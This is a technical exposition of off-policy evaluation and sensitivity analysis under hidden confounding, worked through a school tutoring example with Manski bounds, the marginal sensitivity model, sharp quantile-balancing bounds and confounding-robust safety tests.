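Data are missing at random if, given what was observed, the missing values had no influence on which values are missing. *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart* (Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues, 2008) proves that for any model in which data are not missing at random, there is another in which they are, and it fits the observed data equally well. The proof separates the model into a part that the data determine and a part that describes the missing values, then replaces the second part, which can't affect the fit. In the tutoring example, this means replacing 0.37 with 0.73. Robins (2015) presents a related theorem by Gill, van der Laan and himself. If every person has some chance of having complete data, the assumption that data are missing at random is compatible with every possible distribution of the observed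 data, so no dataset can refute it.

An analyst can test for confounding after assuming a mathematical form for the outcomes and for the teachers' choices, but Molenberghs and colleagues point out that the test depends on that form, which the data can't fully verify.

Evidence of confounding therefore has to come from outside the log. Teachers can say what they noticed, and the school can start recording it. Hernán and Robins recommend using expert knowledge like this, but warn that no number of recorded variables makes the assumption testable. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a model to find the patients whose predicted outcomes differ most between the new policy and what clinicians did. Experts can then read those patients' charts for information that the dataset lacks. They tested the method on simulated sepsis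 records that hid blood glucose and diabetes status, where off-policy evaluation overestimated how well the new policy would perform.

### Stored action probabilities

A log can support a valid bound without recording the confounder if it contains the probability that the decision-maker actually used. Suppose tutoring software, not a teacher, made the choices at the first school. It estimated motivation from how pupils typed, then offered help with probability 0.8 or 0.2 depending on the estimate. It stored that probability with each decision but discarded the motivation estimate.

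The analyst now gives each helped pupil a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25 or 1/0.2 = 5, according to the stored probability. The estimate is (3,400 × 1.25 + 250 × 5)/10,000 = 0.55, the true value. This works because a share β(1 | u) of the pupils with U = u got help, and each of those counts 1/β(1 | u) times, so the weighted results average r(1, u) over all pupils with U = u. Averaging over u then gives the value of always helping. The weights depend only on the stored probability, so the analyst doesn't need to know u or even what kind of variable it was.

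The largest weight is now 5 instead of 2, so Hoeffding's bound with 10,000 pupils is about 0.489, and the safety test rejects the policy. The value of never helping, estimated from the same log, is 0.60, which is correct and higher than the value of current practice. Certifying that improvement with Hoeffding's bound would take about 60,000 pupils.

Chandak, Niekum and colleagues (2021), in *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove the general version for sequences of decisions. Their method bounds the whole distribution of returns, including its median and its worst outcomes as well as its mean, and they state that it can handle unobserved confounders. Let oₜ be everything the behavior policy saw at step t, and õₜ what the evaluation policy will see. The importance weight is

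∏ₜ π(aₜ | õₜ) / β(aₜ | oₜ).

The proof writes out the probability of a complete trajectory, including unrecorded hidden states. As in the original derivation, only the action probabilities remain in the ratio. The log must contain β(aₜ | oₜ) for each action taken, but it doesn't need to contain oₜ.

The stored number must be the probability of the action given everything the system used to choose it. If the software had stored its overall rate of help, 0.5, the estimate would again be 0.73. The action must also be drawn with the stored probability. If teachers could override the software for pupils they considered promising, the logged numbers would no longer be the pupils' actual probabilities of getting help.

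Overlap must hold for the hidden variable as well. If the software helped every motivated pupil and nobody else, the nominal propensity would still be 0.5, overlap would look excellent, and the nominal estimate for always helping would be 0.85. The stored probabilities would all be 1 or 0, which would show that the log contains no unmotivated pupils who were helped. Weighting by the stored probabilities would give 0.425, which is too low but safe for a lower bound.

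For the same reason, the analyst shouldn't replace the stored probabilities with fitted ones. A fitted propensity can give a better estimate than the true one when the register contains every confounder, but here a model fitted to the register would return 0.5 and bring back the bias. The analyst can still use the earlier correction for chance that keeps the true propensities.

Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that the behavior policy's action probabilities may not exist when people made the decisions. If the policy used only variables in the log, an analyst can estimate the probabilities but loses the finite-sample guarantee. If it used other variables, the analyst can recover only the average propensity among people with the same record, and the value estimate doesn't converge to the true value unless stronger assumptions hold. Their claim to handle unobserved confounders therefore doesn't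 extend to an ordinary teacher's register.

Software logs can have hidden confounding too. Namkoong and colleagues note that automated systems at technology companies also depend on features that nobody logs. Randomizing with a known probability protects against this, and *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* observes that ignorability then holds by construction. A teacher could get the same protection by using any impressions she likes to choose a probability for each pupil, writing it down and letting a random draw decide.

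### Confounders that the new policy can't use

Sometimes the log does contain the confounder, but the new policy won't have access to it. Coston and colleagues call this runtime confounding. One of their examples is a child-abuse hotline, where staff decide which reports to investigate. The calls are recorded, but the software can't process speech fast enough for a risk score while the call worker is deciding. In other cases, the law forbids using a variable such as race, or a university wants a simple rule that leaves out what students told their advisers.

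Runtime confounding is solvable because the analyst can use the confounding variable to evaluate the policy even if the policy can't use it to act. Suppose the school had recorded motivation but its rules barred the new policy from considering it. The analyst could estimate the propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 from the log, weight by them and get 0.55. *Reinforcement Learning Under Runtime Confounding* (Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues, 2026) extends this to sequences. The numerator of its weight uses only the information available to the new policy, while the denominator uses the full record.

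It is a mistake to delete the forbidden variable before the analysis begins, though Coston and colleagues say that discarding such variables before training is common practice. In the tutoring example, deleting motivation changes the estimate from 0.55 to 0.73 and makes a solvable problem unsolvable. Coston and colleagues also show that guessing the deleted variable from the remaining ones when the policy is in use doesn't remove the bias.

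Kim and colleagues measured the effect of omitting confounders in simulations with 8,000 trajectories of five decisions each. The new policy could use 20 variables but not three others. As those three became stronger confounders, the method that deleted them produced worse policies, and its 95% intervals contained the true value far less than 95% of the time. The method that kept them in the denominator maintained its coverage. Barnatchez and colleagues likewise warn in *Debiased Machine Learning for Conformal Prediction of Counterfactual Outcomes Under Runtime Confounding* (2026) that ignoring important confounders during training can cause severe miscoverage in intervals for individual outcomes.

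The correction doesn't always matter. In a simulator of Alzheimer's disease, Kim and colleagues withheld a cognitive test score, the disease subtype and four biomarkers from the new policy. Policies learned with and without the correction had similar values. Giving the policy access to the subtype raised its value by 6.05 in the simulator's units, while none of the other five variables changed it by more than 0.14. A hospital can estimate such gains from its own log because the log includes the withheld variables. But the method assumes that the full record contains every confounder, which can't be verified from the log.

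## What can confounded logs of one decision still tell us?

A log of confounded decisions still rules out some values for a new policy. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) calls a quantity partially identified if the observed distribution is compatible with more than one value of it. The analyst then looks for the full range of compatible values, which depends on how much confounding is allowed. This range remains even when the log is large enough to eliminate sampling error.

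### Bounds with no assumption about the teachers

In the tutoring example, half the pupils got help and 73% of them passed. Those pupils add 0.5 × 0.73 = 0.365 to the value of always helping, whatever the teachers' reasons for helping them. Nobody knows how the other half would have done with help, but their pass rate must be between 0 and 1, so they add between 0 and 0.5. The value of always helping is therefore between 0.365 and 0.865.

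Manski (1999), in *Treatment Choice under Ambiguity Induced by Inferential Problems*, gives the general form. If every result lies between K₀ and K₁, then among people with the same record

E[R | A = a] Pr(A = a) + K₀ Pr(A ≠ a) ≤ E[R(a)] ≤ E[R | A = a] Pr(A = a) + K₁ Pr(A ≠ a).

The range is narrow for an action that nearly everyone got and wide for a rare one. For never helping, it runs from 0.21 to 0.71. Subtracting this range from the one for always helping puts the effect of help between −0.345 and 0.655. Without the log, the school could say only that the effect was between −1 and 1, a range twice as wide. But Manski proves that a range of this kind always includes zero, so the school can't tell from the log alone which of two actions is better.

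When returns are never negative, the lower bound for any policy counts each logged return at most once, so it can't exceed the logged average. A safety test that requires a new policy to beat current practice would therefore never approve one.

### Two ways to limit hidden confounding

Narrower bounds require a limit on how strongly unrecorded reasons influenced the teachers. Two widely used models define this limit in terms of odds, the probability of getting help divided by the probability of not getting it.

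Rosenbaum's 1987 model assumes that the odds of getting help differ by at most a factor Γ between any two pupils with the same record. Tan's 2006 marginal sensitivity model assumes that each pupil's true odds differ by at most a factor Γ from the nominal odds, which are based on the average probability of getting help for that record. In both models, Γ = 1 means no hidden confounding. Neither model restricts what the hidden variable is or how strongly it affects results.

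The same value of Γ sets a different limit in each model. In the tutoring example, the nominal odds are 1, the motivated pupils' odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the others' odds are 0.2/0.8 = 1/4. Tan's Γ is therefore 4, but Rosenbaum's is 16, because the motivated pupils' odds are 16 times the others'. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) proves that Tan's model with limit Γ implies Rosenbaum's with limit Γ², since two pupils' odds can each differ from the nominal odds by a factor of Γ, in opposite directions. It also proves that Rosenbaum's model with limit Γ implies Tan's with the same limit, provided the true propensities are compatible with the log, because the nominal odds must then lie between the lowest and highest true odds.

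Rosenbaum's model suits studies that match similar people in pairs or groups. Tan's model is more convenient for off-policy evaluation because it limits each importance weight directly.

### From odds to weights

Let e be the nominal propensity of help and e₀ a pupil's true propensity. The marginal sensitivity model assumes

(1/Γ) × e/(1 − e) ≤ e₀/(1 − e₀) ≤ Γ × e/(1 − e).

Taking reciprocals gives limits on (1 − e₀)/e₀, which equals 1/e₀ − 1. Adding 1 then gives limits on the inverse propensity:

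1 + (1/Γ)(1/e − 1) ≤ 1/e₀ ≤ 1 + Γ(1/e − 1).

The 1 in the weight counts the helped pupil herself, and the rest is the number of unhelped pupils she stands for. If one pupil in five got help, each helped pupil nominally stands for four others and has a weight of 5. At Γ = 2 she might stand for as few as two or as many as eight, so her weight is between 3 and 9. If 95% of pupils got help, even Γ = 4 allows weights only between 1.01 and 1.21, because there are few unhelped pupils for each helped pupil to stand for.

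### The worst case for the tutoring example

With e = 0.5 and Γ = 4, the inverse propensities lie between 1.25 and 5, which are the true weights of the motivated and unmotivated pupils. The analyst doesn't know which pupils were motivated, so the worst case assigns the weights according to their results.

In the log, 36.5% of all pupils got help and passed, and 13.5% got help and failed. To find the lowest possible pass rate under always helping, the analyst gives every helped pupil who passed the lowest weight, 1.25, which yields 0.365 × 1.25 = 0.456. Correct weights must also average 1 over all pupils, counting unhelped pupils as 0, so the remaining 0.544 must come from helped pupils who failed. This requires giving them a weight of 0.544/0.135 = 4.03, which is within the limits, so a pass rate of 0.456 is possible.

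To find the highest possible value, the analyst gives every failure the lowest weight, 1.25. The failures then contribute 0.135 × 1.25 = 0.169, and the passes, with a weight of 2.28, contribute the remaining 0.831. At Γ = 4, the value of always helping could therefore be anywhere from 0.456 to 0.831. This range includes both the true value of 0.55 and the 0.575 that the teachers achieve now.

At smaller values of Γ, the averaging condition also raises the lower bound. With Γ = 2, weights are between 1.5 and 3. Giving every pass a weight of 1.5 would yield 0.548, but the failures would then need a weight of 3.35, which is above the maximum. Failures can contribute at most 0.135 × 3 = 0.405, so the passes must contribute at least 1 − 0.405 = 0.595.

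The table compares this range with two cruder ones. The first doesn't require the weights to average 1. The second doesn't either, but it divides by the total weight, as weighted importance sampling does.

| Γ | Weights may average anything | Result divided by total weight | Weights must average 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.730 | 0.730 | 0.730 |
| 1.5 | 0.608 to 0.913 | 0.643 to 0.802 | 0.663 to 0.775 |
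| 2 | 0.548 to 1.095 | 0.575 to 0.844 | 0.595 to 0.798 |
| 4 | 0.456 to 1.825 | 0.403 to 0.915 | 0.456 to 0.831 |
| 10 | 0.402 to 4.015 | 0.213 to 0.964 | 0.402 to 0.852 |
| Γ at which the lower bound meets 0.575 | 1.74 | 2.00 | 2.15 |

With unrestricted weights, the case for always helping fails at Γ = 1.74. Requiring the weights to average 1 raises that threshold to 2.15 without new data or new assumptions about the teachers. Dividing by the total weight gives part of this improvement, but at Γ = 4 its upper limit is 0.915, above Manski's 0.865. As Γ grows, the range from dividing by the total weight widens towards 0 to 1, while the range in the last column approaches Manski's. *Sensitivity Analysis for Linear Estimators* (2023) likewise treats no confounding, the marginal sensitivity model and Manski-type bounds as special cases of one framework.

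At Γ = 4 the lower bound is well below the true value because the worst case is a hidden variable that predicts results better than motivation does. At the extreme, such a variable would show exactly who would pass with help. Zhao and colleagues, following a suggestion by Robins, use this extreme case to define the true propensity as the probability of help given the record and the potential outcome. Under this definition, pupils who would pass with help had a 66% chance of getting it, and those who would fail had a 30% chance. Their odds differ from the nominal odds by factors of 1.97 and 2.33, so Γ is only 2.33. At that value the lower bound is exactly 0.55. An analyst who asks teachers how much motivation influenced their choices will therefore get a larger Γ, and a looser bound, than one who could ask how closely those choices tracked the eventual results.

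### Logs with many kinds of record

In a real log, pupils have different nominal propensities and results are often marks rather than passes. Zhao and colleagues handle this with an optimization problem. For each helped pupil i, the unknown zᵢ is the factor by which hidden confounding changes the number of unhelped pupils that pupil i stands for. The lower bound on the value of always helping is

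minimum of Σ Yᵢ (1 + zᵢ(1/êᵢ − 1)) / Σ (1 + zᵢ(1/êᵢ − 1)), with every zᵢ between 1/Γ and Γ,

where Yᵢ is the pupil's result and êᵢ the estimated nominal propensity. The upper bound is the maximum. This is a linear-fractional program, meaning that it optimizes a ratio of two linear functions, and a standard change of variables turns it into an ordinary linear program.

A computer can find the lower bound even faster because, in the worst case, every score below some cutoff gets the largest permitted weight and every score above it gets the smallest. Suppose four helped pupils scored 0.3, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, each with a nominal propensity of 0.5, and Γ = 2. The weights are then 3 and 1.5. Giving the larger weight only to the lowest score yields a weighted average of 0.580, giving it to the lowest two yields 0.583, and giving it to the lowest three yields 0.614. The lower bound is the smallest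 of these, 0.580. Once the scores are sorted, the computer needs to check only one cutoff per helped pupil.

### What makes a bound sharp

A bound is sharp if no tighter one follows from the same assumptions and observed distribution. To prove that a lower bound is sharp, one must show that some joint distribution of the pupils' logged data, hidden variable and unseen results satisfies the assumptions, matches the observed distribution, and gives the policy a value equal to the bound or arbitrarily close to it.

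In *Sharp Sensitivity Analysis for Inverse Propensity Weighting via Quantile Balancing*, Dorn and Guo (2021) prove that the program above generally fails this test, because its worst case can use weights that contradict the register. Suppose another school has the same overall figures as the first, but its register divides pupils into two equal groups by quiz score. Half the pupils in each group got help. Among the helped pupils, 95% of the high scorers and 51% of the low scorers passed. At Γ = 2, the program gives failures a weight of 3 and passes a weight of 1.5 in both groups. Most failures are low scorers, so the weighted data imply that 59% of pupils have low scores, while the register shows 50%.

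The sharp bound requires the weights to average correctly within each group. This gives lower bounds of 0.925 for the high scorers and 0.383 for the low scorers. Their average is 0.654, compared with 0.595 for an analyst who ignores quiz scores and 0.575 for the program. Recorded variables that predict results therefore tighten the bound even if they had no influence on who got help.

In general, correct weights must reproduce the average of every function of the recorded situation. That is an infinite number of conditions, and Tan had judged it intractable to include them all. Dorn and Guo show that one is enough for each bound. The reason comes from the shape of the worst case. Among helped pupils with the same record, let q be the share with the lowest results, who get the largest weight. The average weight must be 1/e, so

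q[1 + Γ(1/e − 1)] + (1 − q)[1 + (1/Γ)(1/e − 1)] = 1/e.

Subtracting 1 from both sides and dividing by (1/e − 1) cancels the propensity e and leaves qΓ + (1 − q)/Γ = 1, so q = 1/(Γ + 1). At Γ = 2, a third of helped pupils with that record have results below the cutoff, and at Γ = 4, a fifth do. The cutoff is a conditional quantile, so an analyst can estimate it by quantile regression on the helped pupils' results.

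The method, called quantile balancing, also requires the weighted average of this one quantile to equal its average across all pupils. In the quiz-score example, the lower-third quantile is a pass for high scorers and a failure for low scorers. With a pass scored as 1 and a failure as 0, the high scorers must therefore have half the total weight, which raises their lower bound to 0.925. The low scorers need no separate condition, because if every pass gets the smallest weight, the weight left for each failure is already within the permitted range.

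The improvement can be arbitrarily large. In one of Dorn and Guo's examples, the result equals a recorded variable plus independent noise with standard deviation 1, and half the people at each level of that variable are treated. At Γ = 2, the sharp range for the average treated result is ±0.27, however much the recorded variable varies. The older range is at least √(σ² + 1) times as wide, where σ is the recorded variable's standard deviation, so it is more than three times as wide when σ = 3.

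When results are normally distributed around their predicted values, the sharp range for the average effect is

estimated effect ± (Γ² − 1)/Γ × φ(Φ⁻¹(Γ/(Γ + 1))) × average σ(s),

where σ(s) is the standard deviation of results that the record and action leave unexplained, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and distribution function. The margin is 0.55 of that standard deviation at Γ = 2 and 1.05 at Γ = 4. A conclusion is therefore more robust if the estimated effect is large or the recorded variables predict results well.

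Estimating the quantiles badly is fairly safe: Dorn and Guo prove that, in large samples, a wrong quantile model makes the range too wide rather than too narrow. Their estimation guarantees assume continuous results, so they cover marks but not passes and failures, although the formulas for the sharp range cover both. They applied the method to the wages of 668 young American craftsmen and labourers, for whom the ordinary weighted estimate showed a positive effect of union membership. At Γ = 2, the 90% confidence interval from quantile balancing still excluded zero, while the one from the older program included it because of a weakness in the method, not the data.

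*Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) shows how to combine the ranges for policies that choose among several actions. The sharp lower bound on a policy's value is the average of the sharp lower bounds for each action, weighted by how often the policy takes that action in each situation. In the original tutoring example, never helping has a range of 0.263 to 0.638 at Γ = 4. Averaging this with the range for always helping gives 0.359 to 0.734 for a policy that helps a random half of the pupils. The teachers also help half of the pupils, but copying their recorded behavior doesn't narrow the range, because choosing pupils at random doesn't reproduce the teachers' unrecorded reasons for choosing them.

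### A kernel and convex formulation

The averaging condition is hard to use directly when the register is detailed. If no two pupils have the same record, requiring the weights to average 1/e within each record would set every weight to its nominal value. The range would shrink to a single number, as though there were no confounding. Dorn and Guo avoid this by fitting a quantile model first.

*A Convex Framework for Confounding Robust Inference* (Ishikawa, He and Kanamori, 2024) instead uses a kernel, the kind of similarity measure also used in the confidence bounds based on the Bellman equation. It requires the weights to balance a limited set of functions built from the kernel, so that pupils with similar records share a condition. Because these conditions are linear and the set of permitted weights is convex, any local minimum is the global minimum. Quantile balancing is a special case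 of this method.

Leaving out some balance conditions allows more possibilities in the worst-case search, so apart from sampling error, a poor kernel makes the lower bound too low rather than too high. Ishikawa and colleagues identify kernels that eliminate this error, and they prove that the estimate then converges to the sharp bound. For simplicity, they assume that the analyst knows the nominal propensities. With a teacher's register, the propensities would have to be estimated, which would add further error.

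The framework also covers continuous actions, such as hours of tutoring. The probability of any exact number of hours is zero, so an odds ratio is undefined. *Sharp Bounds on Continuous Treatment Effects under Unobserved Confounding* (2026) describes several recent bounds for such actions, including some based on a continuous version of the marginal sensitivity model.

### When an odds limit is implausible

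An odds limit must hold for every pupil, so a few extreme cases can make Γ very large. Suppose the teachers help 2% of pupils with probability 0.99, for reasons they never record, and everyone else with probability 0.49. The nominal propensity is 0.5. Even though hidden reasons barely affected 98% of the decisions, Γ must be at least 99.

Ishikawa and colleagues' model instead limits the overall difference between the nominal and true action probabilities, measured by an f-divergence, one of a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. By that measure, the average difference is about 0.03 in this example and 0.22 at the first school, where teachers chose by motivation. An odds limit would rank the two schools in the opposite order.

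*A General Approach for Assessing Sensitivity to Violations of Causal Assumptions* (2026) also derives sharp bounds, by assuming that confounding affects at most a share θ of the population, with no limit on its strength there. The bounds narrow to a single number at θ = 0 and equal Manski's at θ = 1. In the tutoring example with θ = 0.2, the worst case is that all the affected pupils went without help and would have failed even with it. The other 30% who went without help would have passed at the usual rate of 73%, so the lower bound is 0.365 + 0.3 × 0.73 = 0.584. Always helping beats current practice as long as confounding affects no more than 21% of pupils. This model suits a school where most decisions followed a written rule and teachers made occasional exceptions.

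*Distributionally Robust Causal Inference with Observational Data* (Bertsimas, Imai and Li, 2022) addresses a different weakness of the marginal sensitivity model. The model estimates how helped pupils would have done without help by reweighting the results of unhelped pupils, counting each between 1/Γ and Γ times. If hidden variables strongly influence both help and results, the two groups may differ so much that no useful limit on these weights is credible.

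The distributional sensitivity model also uses the marks that the helped pupils got. It assumes that without help, these pupils' marks would have had nearly the same distribution, shifted up or down. A parameter δ limits how much the shapes of the two distributions may differ. The model still constructs this unobserved distribution by reweighting the marks of unhelped pupils, but a weight can be zero, so some unhelped pupils may have no counterpart among the helped.

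Suppose unhelped pupils' marks are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and helped pupils' marks evenly from 40 to 90, with an average of 65. If help shifts the distribution of the helped pupils' marks without changing its shape, their marks without help would also have been spread evenly over 50 points, somewhere between 20 and 80. Their average would have been between 45 and 55, so help raised it by 10 to 20 points. This range is the same for any Γ of at least 1.2. The marginal sensitivity model alone, at Γ = 10, allows an effect from −10 to 40.

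The narrower range depends on help having a similar effect on everyone. Bertsimas and colleagues prove that the shapes are close if individual effects vary little compared with the results, but their bound is loose. If marks are normally distributed and individual effects have a standard deviation one tenth that of the marks, the theorem guarantees only that δ is at most 0.22, on a scale that ends at 1. Assuming similar effects is also hard to defend if the new policy is meant to find the pupils who benefit most. The method also relies on a shift in results, which makes sense for marks but not for passes and failures.

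### Are worst-case bounds too pessimistic?

The usual objection is that these ranges are too wide to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* recounts that in 1953 Cochran considered worst-case bounds for surveys with missing answers but abandoned them because they were often very conservative. *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement* also calls policy choice based on Manski-type bounds highly conservative, because it ignores the log's information on how recorded variables influenced the choice of action.

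The objection is partly right. Manski's bounds can't support a useful safety test. The marginal sensitivity model can also be too cautious, because it allows for a hidden variable that predicts outcomes perfectly. Hess and colleagues warn that bounds that aren't sharp make policies even more cautious. But using sharp bounds removes only the pessimism that comes from the method. If a sharp range is wide, narrowing it requires another assumption or other data.

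Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, argues that researchers who report a single number often rely on assumptions they can't defend, a habit he calls "incredible certitude". Research on beta carotene illustrates the danger. Zhao and colleagues cite a 1990 review of observational studies that concluded the data strongly supported a protective effect against lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomized trial found 18% more lung cancer among the men who took beta carotene.

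Bounds also show which assumption a conclusion depends on. Anyone who accepts the tutoring log must agree that the value of always helping is between 0.365 and 0.865. Under the marginal sensitivity model, concluding that always helping beats current practice also requires assuming that Γ is below 2.15. This assumption is about how the teachers made their decisions, so the school can investigate it by asking them.

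Sometimes the answer strengthens the original conclusion. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a genetic predisposition might explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. In 1959, Cornfield and colleagues calculated that the predisposition would then have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, which few people thought likely.

Credible extra information can also narrow the range. One source is an instrument, a variable that influences the action but has no other connection to the outcome, such as a lottery for places that some winners turn down. *Sharp Instrumental Variable Bounds under The Marginal Sensitivity Model* (Olivas-Martinez and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) derives sharp bounds that combine an instrument with a limit on hidden confounding. It uses data from the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment to show how the combination can strengthen conclusions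 about Medicaid coverage and emergency-department visits.

An analyst can still make a decision when the range is wide. Manski's 1999 paper discusses the maximin rule, which chooses the option with the highest lower bound. He considers this a reasonable preference, but not the only correct one. At Γ = 4, the lower bounds are 0.456 for always helping and 0.263 for never helping, while current practice has a known value of 0.575, so the rule selects current practice. At the first school, this avoids the fall of 2.5 percentage points in the pass rate that would result from helping everyone. At the second school, where the teachers toss a coin, the rule misses a gain of 15.5 points unless the analyst knows about the coin and can set Γ to 1.

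## Can a new policy be certified when the logs may be confounded?

To be valid on a confounded log, a safety test must subtract two allowances from the ordinary estimate. The first is for sampling error and shrinks as the log grows. The second covers the range of values that a given Γ permits, and more data doesn't reduce it.

### The simplest valid test

Under the marginal sensitivity model, every record has a lowest and a highest possible weight. When returns are never negative, using the lowest weight for every record can only lower the average. The analyst therefore computes

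Xᵢ = π(aᵢ | sᵢ) × [1 + (1/Γ)(1/β(aᵢ | sᵢ) − 1)] × Rᵢ,

where β is the nominal propensity, averages the Xᵢ and subtracts Hoeffding's allowance. If the model holds at the chosen Γ, the mean of the Xᵢ is at most V(π), so the result exceeds V(π) with probability at most δ.

In the tutoring example, 36.5% of the 10,000 pupils got help and passed, and current practice has a value of 0.575. At Γ = 2, the lowest weight for a helped pupil is 1.5, so the estimate for always helping is 0.365 × 1.5 = 0.548. Subtracting 0.018 for sampling error gives a 95% lower bound of 0.529, which is below the value of current practice, so the policy can't be certified. At Γ = 1.5, the lowest weight is 1.67 and the lower bound is 0.588, so the policy can be certified.

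The approval is a mistake because the true value of always helping is 0.55. The true Γ is 4, so Γ = 1.5 was too small. In repeated logs of this size, the test at Γ = 1.5 would approve the harmful policy about 95% of the time. Γ = 2 is also too small, but the test still gives the right result because its worst case is more severe than the confounding that motivation caused.

The next table shows the two allowances at Γ = 2. Each row starts from the ordinary estimate of 0.73.

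| Pupils in the log | Allowance for hidden confounding | Allowance for sampling error | Typical 95% lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.183 | 0.058 | 0.489 |
| 10,000 | 0.183 | 0.018 | 0.529 |
| 100,000 | 0.183 | 0.006 | 0.542 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.183 | 0.002 | 0.546 |

At Γ = 2, this test would not approve the policy even with an unlimited log, but a test that counts failures could. The analyst can give every helped pupil who failed the highest weight, 3, and subtract the resulting failure rate from 1. In a very large log this gives 1 − 0.135 × 3 = 0.595, the sharp bound for this example. The larger weight doubles the allowance for sampling error, so with 10,000 pupils the bound is 0.558, and the test typically needs about 34,000 pupils to approve the policy. At Γ = 4, counting failures gives a looser bound than counting passes. The analyst should choose between the two before seeing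 the results, or divide δ between them.

The calculation so far assumes that the value of current practice is known, but the analyst can drop this assumption by bounding the improvement directly. At Γ = 2, each helped pupil who passed counts 1.5 − 1 = 0.5, each unhelped pupil who passed counts −1, and everyone else counts 0. These values have a range of 1.5, as the weighted returns did, so the allowance for sampling error and the decision stay the same.

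To account for estimation error in the nominal propensity, one can replace it with an upper confidence limit from a separate half of the log, as in the unconfounded case. With 5,000 pupils in each half and an error rate of 2.5% for each step, the upper limit for a propensity of 0.5 is 0.519. The lowest weight at Γ = 2 then falls from 1.5 to 1.46, and the final bound falls from 0.529 to 0.506.

The resulting 95% guarantee holds at any sample size, but only if Γ is at least its true value. The analyst can report the bound for many values of Γ without dividing δ among them, because the bound falls as Γ rises. If it is correct at the true Γ, it is also correct at every larger one. A school that lowers Γ until the policy passes the test has no guarantee.

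### A limit for the next pupil

Ek, Zachariah and colleagues (2023), in *Off-Policy Evaluation with Out-of-Sample Guarantees*, bound a different quantity. Instead of the average result, they bound the loss of one future person who comes under the new policy. A loss is a result for which lower is better, such as marks lost in an exam. For a chosen error rate α, the method returns a limit ℓ that the next pupil's loss should stay within with probability at least 1 − α. It has four steps:

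1. Split the log at random into two parts, and calculate each record's lowest weight W⁻ and highest weight W⁺ from the estimated propensities and Γ.
2. From the first part, take a high quantile of the W⁺ values as a limit w̄ on the new pupil's unknown weight. A number β, smaller than α, sets the chance that this limit is too low.
3. In the second part, estimate the share of losses at or below ℓ, giving low weights to the small losses and high weights to the large ones:

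F̂(ℓ) = Σ W⁻ᵢ [Lᵢ ≤ ℓ] / ( Σ W⁻ᵢ [Lᵢ ≤ ℓ] + Σ W⁺ᵢ [Lᵢ > ℓ] + w̄ ),

where a bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise.

4. Find the smallest ℓ for which F̂(ℓ) ≥ (1 − α)/(1 − β), then repeat for other values of β and keep the lowest limit.

Their Theorem 4.1 states that this limit has the promised coverage. The proof starts by pooling the logged pupils with the new one, without identifying which is new. The chance that a given member of the pool is the new pupil is proportional to its true weight. The true weights are unknown, but the choice of low and high weights in F̂ makes large losses look at least as common as they could be. Repeating the calculation for every α gives a limit curve that describes the whole distribution of losses.

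Γ here limits the ratio between the true odds and the odds from the fitted model, so it must cover estimation error and a badly chosen model as well as hidden confounding. If confounding doubles some pupils' odds and the model estimates a nominal propensity of 0.5 as 0.4, the two errors can combine to a factor of 3. With this definition, the analyst needs no separate confidence limits for the propensities but has to justify a larger Γ.

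One of the two repairs that the theorem's proof needs concerns w̄. The proof takes w̄ from the logged pupils, whose actions the teachers chose, but the new policy chooses the next pupil's action. If that action is rare in the log, most of the logged weights are zero and w̄ can be zero too. Suppose teachers help 2% of pupils at random, each part of the log has 100 pupils, and the school wants a 90% limit for always helping. The method then usually returns the largest loss among the two or so helped pupils in the second part, and the next pupil's loss is within that limit only about 70% of the time. The analyst can prevent this by calculating the first part's weights for the actions that the new policy would take.

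The method also chooses β after seeing the data, although the proof treats it as fixed. Fixing β in advance and requiring F̂(ℓ) ≥ 1 − α + β gives a valid limit. Neither problem matters much when the log contains many records of each action, because w̄ is then one small term in a long sum.

A limit for the next pupil cannot replace a safety test on the mean. When the outcome is pass or fail, the limit curve reduces to a single number, the highest probability of a pass that the method can guarantee. In the tutoring log at Γ = 2, that number is 57.4%, while an unlimited log would give 57.5%. The allowance for sampling error is so small because the probability averages over possible logs as well as possible pupils. A safety test gives a stronger guarantee, that at most 5% of logs will lead to approval of a worse policy, so it has to subtract more for sampling error.

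Limit curves can show harms that don't appear in an average. Ek and colleagues used a US health survey of 1,107 people to compare eating fish or shellfish at most once a month with eating it more than 12 times a month. For women, the estimated average blood mercury under the high-fish policy was about 3.3 micrograms per litre, well below the guideline of 8 for women of childbearing age. But the method could certify only that about 80% of women would stay below 8 at Γ = 1, and about 50% at Γ = 3. For the low-fish policy, it could certify about 95% at both values of Γ.

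In simulations where the true Γ was 2, the limits held when the assumed Γ was 2 or 3 and failed when it was 1. An ordinary weighted quantile, which ignores confounding, also failed. At Γ = 3 the limits were very conservative, and increasing the log from 250 to 1,000 records did not make them less conservative. Rare actions also reduced what the method could certify. When some inverse propensities were as high as 56, the highest probability at which it could give an informative limit fell to just above 60% at Γ = 3, compared with about 90% in the easier cases.

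Another experiment shows that ranking policies by their limits can favor the worse one. It used records of 747 infants, 139 of whom had received special care, and simulated outcomes in which care reduced every child's loss by 4. At Γ = 1, the curve for treating every child was correctly lower. At Γ = 2, the curve for treating no child was lower, although that policy was worse for every child. The worst case penalizes the rarer action more, because the highest permitted weight at Γ = 2 is about three times the lowest for a typical treated child but only about 30% higher than the lowest for an untreated child.

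### Bootstrap intervals

The percentile bootstrap of Zhao and colleagues gives a tighter but approximate bound on the mean. The analyst resamples the log many times, refits the nominal propensities each time, and finds the lowest estimate of the mean that the permitted weights can produce. The 5th percentile of these estimates is the 95% lower bound. Refitting accounts for sampling error in the propensities, and the analyst doesn't need the complicated formula for the estimator's variance.

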